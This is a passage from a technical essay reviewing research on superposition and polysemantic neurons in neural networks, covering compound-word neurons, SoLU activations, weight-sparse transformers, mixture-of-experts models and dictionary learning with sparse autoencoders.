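Some of these properties were compound words. "Social security" reaches the model as two tokens, which it has to combine to get the meaning. The researchers chose 21 such pairs. For each, they collected 2,000 passages that ended in the pair and 8,000 that ended in one of its words combined with a different word. Many single neurons in the early layers separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly.

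In ordinary text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated this neuron most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responded to.

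The summed activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, even though each neuron alone responded to many other things. Superposition predicts this pattern, in which the right phrase activates all three neurons and other phrases that activate one seldom activate the other two. Word pairs are also well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs never interfere by being present together.

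Rotated features are a less likely explanation here. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each compound word with the 50 best axes of a random basis, and the neurons detected the word better. Neurons had also outperformed random axes in AlexNet.

They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combined large input weights with strongly negative biases, which can filter out weak interference. But in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons had the negative biases, so this pattern may show only that a neuron is filtering out interference in its input. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text. Deleting one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. So even if superposition is common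 in the early layers, it may be much less common deeper in the network.

Gurnee and colleagues believe they found superposition, but they acknowledge that showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. Their study tested 21 compound words, far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

They also warn that composition can look like superposition. A probe might need three neurons to detect living female footballers because one neuron stands for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". Shi and colleagues point out that the evidence doesn't rule out something similar for "social security", where each of the three neurons would respond to some finer property of the phrase. Redundancy could also spread one phrase over several neurons.

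### Neurons that GPT-4 could not explain

In 2023, OpenAI tried to use GPT-4 to explain every neuron in the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. By their standard, GPT-4 explained 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons well, or less than 2%.

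This is good evidence that single neurons are the wrong units for short verbal descriptions, but weak evidence about the cause. The rival explanations would also lead to low scores, and GPT-4 may have described some of the neurons incorrectly.

### Loss that falls with width

Language models predict text better as they get larger, with their loss falling along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain why.

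They started with Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but made some features more frequent than others. In many of their experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/iᵅ, so frequencies fall off faster when α is larger. They controlled superposition by changing the training. Weight decay, a standard method that shrinks weights, made the network represent only the most frequent features. A reversed version, which pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, made it represent all the features.

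Without much superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores. A network with m dimensions represents roughly the m most frequent features, and the total frequency of the rest is proportional to

1/mᵅ⁻¹

provided α is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on the data.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many directions spread evenly through m dimensions, the average square of their overlaps is about 1/m, so the loss should also be proportional to 1/m, whatever the feature frequencies. In experiments with three very different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, close to the predicted 1. The rule failed only when frequencies fell off steeply, with α above about 1.5.

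Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss by

L = C/mᵃ + constant

where the constant covers uncertainty in language that no amount of width can remove. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they calculated 0.88 ± 0.06.

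Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and found that token frequencies fall off with α close to 1. Under weak superposition, the exponent should then be close to α − 1, or about zero, and wider models would perform hardly any better.

That argument holds only if tokens are the right features. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and these models have at most several thousand dimensions, so the tokens outnumber the dimensions by design. Nobody knows the frequencies of the more abstract features a model learns. If those frequencies fell off with α = 1.9, a model without superposition would also have an exponent of 0.9.

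Liu and colleagues also analysed only the language-model head, the last table of weights, which turns the final activations into a score for each token. They found that the average squared overlap between its directions falls roughly as 1/m, but random directions would show the same trend. The overlaps can also be much larger than the theory assumes. Luisto's average overlap of 0.27 for the small version of GPT-2, which uses the same token vectors for input and output, implies an average square at least 56 times 1/m. The head also contains no neurons, so the analysis doesn't cover the layers where researchers find polysemantic neurons.

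Another weakness of the fit is that wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues suppose that errors from processing text across layers fall at about the same rate as errors from overlap, but they did not measure this. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied depth and width at a fixed number of parameters in small language models of 152 shapes. Their measure reflects how strongly a model's output responds to changes in its input and how much those responses overlap. From 10 million parameters upwards, shapes with lower loss tended to have lower values of this measure. But Sun and colleagues say it doesn't count features, so it can't show whether features outnumber dimensions either.

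The superposition theory therefore correctly predicts the scaling result, but this is rather indirect evidence for it, and other theories can make the same prediction. Liu and colleagues mention one in which the loss falls as 1/m because many parts of the network do the same task and their errors average out, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

### More facts than neurons

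Defenders of superposition can reply that the answer is obviously yes, even if nobody has counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and think it probably stores facts about more people than that. A full name takes at least two tokens, so the model has to recognise the combination before it can add facts about the person, and a linear combination of the token vectors isn't enough for this. With all the places, phrases and quotations that a model has also learned, features seem bound to outnumber neurons.

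I find this the most persuasive argument for superposition in language models, because it doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of a neuron.

But it depends on each person needing a separate feature. A model could instead describe people by combining attributes such as nationality, profession and century. It would still have to learn separately which attributes go with each name, since a name doesn't reveal that its owner was a chemist. But GPT-3 has far more weights than neurons, and these links could be stored across the weights without each person having a direction in any one layer.

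Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Adler and Shavit (2024) in which a layer uses shared neurons to detect chosen pairs of input features, much as a model might detect a first name followed by a surname. In theory, the number of pairs can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, as long as no more than two input features are present at once. Adler and Shavit set the weights by hand, however, and training may not find such a solution.

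Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a network uses more features than it has dimensions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, so it seemed to be computing with more features than neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the lower loss came from the set-up, which had accidentally mixed a little of the other features into each target. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

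Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a clean version. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Whether a network learns to share neurons between features can therefore depend on the loss function, even when the features are sparse and outnumber the neurons. Language models are trained with a different loss function from these two.

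### Where the question stood in late 2026

The September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues concludes that a shortage of dimensions and incidental effects can both produce polysemantic neurons, in different settings. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. The survey also found no reported packing degree for any trained network, and it lists as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one. It is also unclear whether the share of features in superposition shrinks as models get wider.

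The answer may also differ between kinds of network. Shi and colleagues cite Yıldırım (2026), who studied one layer of a transformer that forecasts time series. Searching for a larger set of directions changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and Yıldırım concluded that the model doesn't need superposition to forecast well. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

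The compound words and the number of rare facts together make it likely that language models hold more features than dimensions in at least some layers. The evidence that this causes most of their polysemantic neurons is much weaker.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Shi and colleagues propose measuring the packing degree of a trained layer against a list of known features. They note that even a result above 1 would not show what caused the sharing. To find that out, researchers would also have to retrain the layer at a different width.

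They could do both with an artificial language. Suppose they invent 10,000 two-word phrases from 1,000 words and give each phrase an arbitrary next word, so the network has to learn every phrase separately. They also include 10,000 control pairs that occur just as often but have no fixed next word. Then they train transformers with a single feed-forward layer only on this language.

That layer has 2,000 neurons, and the researchers would first count how many phrases a readout of the chosen kind can recover from it. If the readout recovers 6,000 and does much worse on the control pairs, the packing degree is 3. The control pairs matter because even a random layer makes some combinations readable. To check whether the network uses what the readout finds, the researchers would remove one phrase's direction and see whether the prediction changes only for that phrase.

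The second step is to widen the layer to 10,000 and then 40,000 neurons, and retrain with different starting weights and learning rates. If phrases share neurons because there are too few, the sharing should largely disappear once there are enough neurons for every phrase. If chance collisions cause the sharing, the formula of Lecomte and colleagues predicts about 2,500 shared neurons in the 10,000-neuron layer and 625 in the 40,000-neuron layer, with different phrases sharing neurons in each run. Rotating the axes and varying the amount of dropout would test the other two explanations.

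If several causes operate at once, the experiment could estimate how much each contributes. The result would apply directly only to small networks trained on an artificial language. Repeating the test on an ordinary language model would require a reasonably complete list of its features, which nobody has.

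## From reading neurons to changing the network or the basis, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, researchers hoped to list a network's features by going through its neurons. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, and concluded that the typical neuron is understandable even if it looks mysterious at first. Their best-studied examples were neurons that detect curves, which they tested on artificial curves and rotated photographs. They also built replacement neurons with weights set by hand, and these reproduced much of the original behaviour. Polysemantic neurons were exceptions, but Olah and colleagues still called them a major challenge because they make the weights hard to interpret.

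### One weight for 25 connections

Suppose one neuron responds to cats, cars and three other things, and a neuron in the next layer responds to dogs, trucks and three other things. If each of these ten features had its own neuron, 25 weights would connect the two groups, and each could have a different value. The two polysemantic neurons have only one weight between them. If it is 0.5, a car counts as evidence for a truck, which makes sense, but a cat counts as equally strong evidence for a truck. A researcher can't tell from the weight which of the 25 connections the network uses and which are side effects. If a neuron in a third layer also responds to five things, there are 125 possible paths through the three neurons.

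Other neurons may cancel the side effects. Say a cat activates both the first neuron and a neighbour at strength 1, while a car activates only the first neuron. If the neighbour's weight to the truck neuron is −0.5, a cat adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a car adds 0.5. Only the car then counts as evidence for a truck, but a researcher has to know how each feature is spread over the neurons to see this.

Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" networks with polysemantic neurons into larger ones in which every neuron represents one feature, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Both ideas became much more important when researchers turned to language models, where polysemantic neurons seemed to be far more common.

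### Explaining language models without neurons

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Attention layers contain heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward layers contain the neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers with only one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was a co-author.

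Once the heads in such a model have determined which tokens to copy from, the remaining steps are linear. The researchers could therefore multiply the weights together and split a one-layer model into a sum of separate paths:

score for the next token = direct path from the current token + one path for each head

Each path starts and ends with tokens, whose meanings are known, so nobody has to interpret the activations in between. The direct path captures which token usually follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The path through a head captures three-token patterns, in which an earlier token and the current one together make a third more likely. For example, an earlier "bread" might make "butter" more likely after "and".

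Models with two attention layers also developed what the researchers called induction heads. These look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They need two layers because a head in the first layer has to add information about the previous token to each position. Induction heads worked even on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so they don't depend on which words usually go together.

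The same method fails for feed-forward layers, because the nonlinear function in each neuron prevents researchers from multiplying together the weights on either side of it. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues thought their method could account for less than the remaining third. They called this "a major weakness of our work". In their view, the clearest way forward required individually interpretable neurons, but they had found few.

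The residual stream, which carries information between layers, posed a related problem. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 such layers have added their output to the stream, so their neurons outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. The researchers inferred that the layers must somehow communicate in superposition.

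### An activation function that discourages sharing

If ordinary training produces neurons that are hard to interpret, researchers can try changing the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the feed-forward layers with one that they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax for neuron i is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons in the layer. Each value is between 0 and 1, and the values for the layer add up to 1. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately, but under SoLU, a strongly active neuron suppresses the others.

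This penalises features that are spread over several neurons. Consider a layer of eight neurons and two features whose inputs to the layer both have length 4:

| Feature | Input to the neurons | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4 on one, 0 on seven | 3.5 on one, 0 on seven | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Spread over four neurons | 2 on four, 0 on four | 0.44 on four, 0 on four | 0.9 | 2.8 |

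SoLU leaves the feature on one neuron almost unchanged but shrinks the feature spread across several neurons to less than a quarter of its length. Training should therefore favour features that line up with individual neurons.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Adding LayerNorm, a standard step that subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, recovered the lost performance. With this addition, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

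### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues then tested whether the SoLU neurons were easier to understand. They took 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. Some of the researchers evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They usually saw about 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron, and had one or two minutes to find a rule. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

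In models with between one and 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the new activation function probably accounted for only part of the gain.

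The SoLU models also helped the researchers understand the first feed-forward layers, where they had made almost no progress before. Neurons in these layers often combined tokens into words or distinguished the same token in different languages. For example, one neuron responded to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer seemed to respond to numbers only when they were counts of people.

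But the test considered only strong activations. In a later note, the researchers wrote that further experiments had made them more pessimistic about this measure. They doubted that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active usually has one meaning in general, especially in a network that uses SoLU, which is designed to make strong activations cleaner. So although the rise to 60% is good evidence that SoLU changes what strongly activates a neuron, it only weakly supports the claim that 60% of the neurons are monosemantic.

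### Features hidden in small activations

The extra LayerNorm gives its output the same length whether or not SoLU has shrunk the activations, as the table shows. As a side effect, a feature spread over several neurons can pass through SoLU as small activations and be scaled back up afterwards.

It can do this only when no feature aligned with a neuron is strongly active. In the example, the spread feature alone produces a gap of 2 after LayerNorm between its four neurons and the idle ones. If a feature aligned with another neuron is active at strength 4 at the same time, the gap shrinks to about 0.2. Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU models have one tier of features that align with neurons and dominate when present, and a second tier that matters mostly when the first is absent.

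To look for the hidden tier, one of the researchers studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, as the theory predicts. However, he knew which stage each example came from, and he studied only one neuron.

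SoLU could therefore make a network look better understood than it was. Someone who examined only the activations before LayerNorm might label most neurons and miss the features the network represents with small activations.

### Why a partial success favoured superposition

This result strengthened the researchers' belief in superposition. Discouraging features from sharing neurons made the models much worse, and their performance recovered once features spread across neurons could pass through again. If the sharing were only accidental, a network should have been able to separate the features with little loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real evidence for preferring superposition to the alternatives, but acknowledged that it was circumstantial.

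SoLU alone may also have performed badly because it suppresses features that are active together, even if each has its own neuron. If four of the eight neurons in the example each represent one feature, and all four are active at 4, each comes out at about 1 instead of the 3.5 it would reach if it were active alone. LayerNorm might have helped by correcting the scale of the activations, which is why the researchers first added it. The experiment can't show how much of the recovery came from this correction and how much from superposition.

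It also didn't count features. The drop in performance is evidence against the idea that features are merely rotated away from the neuron axes, since a network could in principle rotate them back without performing worse. But the drop could also reflect the loss of useful redundancy, or difficulty in training with the new function.

Still, the experiment changed the requirements for a solution. If features outnumber neurons, rotating the axes isn't enough to separate them. Researchers would have to train a different kind of network or look for more directions than there are neurons.

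### Three strategies

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues presented their toy models along with three strategies for solving superposition: train networks without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary network afterwards, or combine the two. They considered superposition solved if a method could list all of a network's features. With such a list, researchers could also unfold the network's activations into those of a larger network with one neuron for each feature.

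In the toy models, L1 regularization of the activations is enough to prevent superposition, though it raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a large drop in performance if superposition were prevented in language models, because many features there are extremely rare. They guessed that their own names appear far less than once in a million tokens, yet language models had learned facts about several of them. A network that shares neurons among such features may perform as well as a much larger one that doesn't.

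Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a model is limited by computation rather than by its number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward neurons into blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can then skip the neurons for German text when it processes French. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so features have less need to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition.

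Finding the directions after training leaves the network and its performance unchanged. The researchers would need an overcomplete basis, one with more directions than dimensions, but they wouldn't know how many directions to look for. Unlike neurons, the directions also wouldn't correspond to physical parts of the network. For a large language model, the search would start from a table of activations for millions of neurons on billions of tokens, and might have to find a thousand times as many directions as neurons. Training would also have already fixed how much the features overlap, whereas training designed to avoid superposition would favor less overlap. A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this strategy to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

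The combined strategy would reduce superposition during training and then search for the directions that remain. Elhage and colleagues argued that a small reduction should barely raise the loss. Training adjusts the amount of superposition until slightly more or less of it would no longer lower the loss. Near such a minimum, the increase in loss typically grows with the square of the change, so a 1% reduction raises the loss about a hundredth as much as a 10% reduction. Larger reductions soon raise it substantially.

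Elhage and colleagues were fairly hopeful that superposition could disappear completely, because in the toy models it appears abruptly at certain levels of sparsity and is absent below them. A network without superposition would be useful even if it performed poorly, because it could supply the list of features that researchers lack when they study ordinary networks.

### Have experts reduced superposition?

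In 2022, the researchers suggested that superposition might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not been more successful, since it already gave ordinary models a way to exploit rare features. Mixture-of-experts models have since become the dominant way to build large language models, which makes this suggestion more important.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested whether experts reduce superposition by dividing a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions into 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided model had the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. But the undivided model also had the lowest loss, though the gap between it and the divided models narrowed with more experts. The test kept the total number of dimensions fixed,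 whereas the 2022 argument was that experts allow a model to have more neurons for the same computation.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 real language models, some with experts and some without. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, using between 1 and 64 neurons. In models with experts, a probe on a single neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on many, while in ordinary models it usually did much worse. A model with experts that used about 1 billion parameters per token did better on this test than a related ordinary model that used 7 billion. The advantage was larger in models that sent each token to a smaller share of their experts.

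These results agree with the prediction, but the test favoured experts. Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert's probes only on tokens that the model had sent to that expert, so routing had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the best expert's result, and a model with many experts offers more chances to find a good neuron. Finally, the probes show only that a neuron detects a given concept, and it may still respond to other things that the researchers didn't test.

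### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in their sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so spreading a concept over many neurons would leave fewer connections for other computations.

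For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, which has nine connections, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

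Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is stronger evidence for an explanation than giving a neuron a plausible label.

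The approach has not eliminated polysemanticity. Some parts of these circuits have one meaning across all the training data, but others don't. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several parts that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models are too narrow, with thousands of neurons in a layer rather than millions.

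The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both performance and interpretability. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues reported that preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult.

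A sparse model might instead help to explain an ordinary one. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to retrain an existing model so that its attention uses fewer connections. After GPT-2 was retrained this way, only about 40% to 50% of its most important attention heads on two tasks were the same as before, so the simpler circuits are only a partial guide to how the original model worked.

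### Testing individual weights

A circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on text like the model's training data. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as after verbs of speech. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25%.

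On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed the test. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse version and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In Pythia's smallest model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training therefore makes a larger share of nonzero weights interpretable, but about 85% failed even in the best model. Some of those may have effects too small to measure.

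Researchers may also have given up on ordinary neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. This makes neurons more useful than they seemed in 2021. But a circuit with few neurons can still contain polysemantic ones, and a weight between two polysemantic neurons still stands for several possible connections.

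## Dictionary learning as a way to find the basis

Researchers use dictionary learning, or sparse coding, to find an overcomplete basis in a trained network. They look for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them.

### Two tables in place of one

Suppose a researcher records the activations of a layer on many inputs. The result is a table H with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Elhage and colleagues describe the task as finding two other tables, A and B, such that

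H ≈ AB

Each row of B is a direction in activation space. Each row of A gives the amount of each direction in one input's activations, and most of its entries should be zero. Without this sparsity requirement the task would be trivial, since the rows of B could be the neuron axes and A could equal H.

A common way to find the two tables is to minimise

‖H − AB‖² + λ Σ|Aᵢⱼ|

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is an L1 penalty on the coefficients in A, weighted by λ. Directions can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise long directions with tiny coefficients could make the penalty negligible. Many versions also rule out negative coefficients. The classic algorithms alternate between looking for sparse coefficients with the directions fixed and adjusting the directions.

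The three features at 120 degrees in a layer of two neurons make a good test. Suppose that only one of them is ever present at a time, and that the first gives the activations (1, 0). Here is how three different dictionaries would rebuild that vector without negative coefficients:

| Dictionary of three directions | How it rebuilds (1, 0) | Sum of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| The features' own directions | 1 of the first | 1 |
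| The same set rotated by 30 degrees | 1.15 of one and 0.58 of another | 1.73 |
| The same set rotated by 60 degrees | 1 of one and 1 of another | 2 |

All three dictionaries can rebuild every activation exactly, so the error term can't tell them apart. Only the penalty favours the correct one.

Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions in data, would fail here. It finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible, so in two dimensions it can return at most two. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, and the two components could be any perpendicular pair.

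Dictionary learning with an L1 penalty tends to underestimate how strongly features are present. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, for example, the best coefficient for a feature of strength 1 is 0.9, the value of a that minimises (1 − a)² + 0.2a.

### Photographs and missing measurements

In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from small patches of natural photographs. Each direction in the dictionary was itself a small picture, and most showed a short edge at a particular position and angle. They resembled the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to, whereas the principal components of such patches spread across the whole patch. Neuroscientists usually treat the cells as the sparse code and the image as the thing to explain. Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers do the reverse, starting from the neurons and looking for a sparse code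 behind them.

Compressed sensing deals with an easier problem, in which the directions are known and only the coefficients are missing. For example, a signal might consist of 1,000 numbers, all but ten of them zero, and an instrument might record 100 random weighted sums of them. Many signals fit those measurements, but the one with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is usually exactly the original. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed the theory in the mid-2000s. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover any combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k², far more than sparse optimisation like this needs. In dictionary learning the directions are unknown too, so these guarantees don't carry over directly.

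### Dictionaries for word vectors

Language researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors years before anyone used it to interpret a transformer. Arora and colleagues used it to find their atoms of discourse. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word vectors into longer vectors whose entries were mostly zero, which they found easier to interpret and often more useful in standard language tasks.

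In their 2017 method, SPINE, Anant Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with an autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its own input. They checked the result with a word intrusion test, in which an annotator sees the top words for one dimension mixed with an unrelated word and has to pick out the unrelated one. Annotators did this much more reliably for SPINE's dimensions than for those of the original vectors. This test is better than asking people whether they see a pattern, because the chance of guessing correctly is known.

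In 2019 Juexiao Zhang and colleagues, including Olshausen, used dictionary learning to split word vectors into what they called word factors. One decomposition gives "apple" as 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile & IT" and 0.42 "other". The named factors make sense, but the largest share falls under "other".

### A dictionary for BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun proposed that a transformer's activations are also sparse sums of directions, which they called transformer factors.

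Yun and colleagues studied BERT, whose 12 layers each produce 768 numbers per token. Because of the residual stream, a feature from an early layer should still be present in later ones, so they learned one dictionary for all the layers. They describe such dictionaries as typically overcomplete, which for BERT means having more than 768 directions. They allowed no negative coefficients, tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3, and settled on 0.27. They also gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. Training took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

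To find out where a factor emerges, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer. Factors that peaked early usually stood for one sense of a word. One of them picked out "left" as a verb, as in "he left the country". Its top examples in the input layer mixed several senses of "left", but by layer 4 only the verb remained.

Most factors that peaked after layer 6 stood for patterns in phrases and sentences, such as a run of adjectives or a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. Yun and colleagues called these mid-level factors. High-level factors depended on longer stretches of text, such as a passage that repeats itself or the opening of a biography. The two kinds peaked in similar layers, so the researchers separated them by reading the examples. They also masked random words to see which ones a factor depended on. For the biography factor, these included the person's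 name, age, career and family relations.

### How good the evidence was

The best check used the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people who knew nothing about the dictionary had labelled every word's part of speech. In the input layer, the factor for "left" was no more active on the verb than on other uses. In layer 4, its coefficient alone identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and an older tagging program scored 94.1%. The comparison slightly favours the factor, because the researchers fitted its threshold to this one word, while the other programs label every word.

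Yun and colleagues also wrote their own test sentences. One factor seemed to detect runs of adjectives, and its strongest example was an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They changed this sentence and measured the factor again in layer 8:

| Test sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
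| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

They took this as confirmation. But the sentence with neutral adjectives scored lower than the one with three adjectives removed, even though it has a longer run of adjectives. The factor may respond partly to the language of reviews, since most of its top examples come from them.

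Other labels are based only on top examples, and some seem neater than those examples justify. The top examples for "light", in the sense of what makes objects visible, also include "a light-brown Volkswagen" and "a light-industrial building". Those for "male name" include the scientific names of a mushroom and a dinosaur. Yun and colleagues compared their factors with BERT's own coordinates, which they found meaningless, but not with random directions. This is a serious gap because Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in the same year that annotators saw patterns in most random directions in BERT.

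### Why few people noticed

The work got some attention. Synced (2021), a technology news site, covered it within weeks as the work of "a Yann LeCun team", and it appeared at a workshop that June. The blogger credwood later wrote in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that it was the most promising work in the area. At that point, Anthropic had published results only on toy models.

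Its framing is probably one reason it had little influence on people who worried about polysemantic neurons. Yun and colleagues presented their dictionary as a visualisation tool to be used alongside probes, not as a solution to polysemanticity. The vectors they analysed have no obvious privileged basis, so nobody had expected the individual coordinates to mean anything. An overcomplete dictionary looked like the answer to a pressing question only after the toy models of September 2022.

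### Recovering features that are known in advance

Three months after the toy models paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They wanted to know whether a very simple method could recover features when the true features were already known.

They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and added up about five at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the sums:

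c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dc

Here x is an activation vector, c holds the coefficients and each column of D is a learned direction of length 1. Training minimises the error in x′ plus an L1 penalty on c. Unlike classic sparse coding, which runs a new search for every input, the autoencoder calculates the coefficients in one step. This takes much less computation on large datasets, but a single step can't always find the best coefficients.

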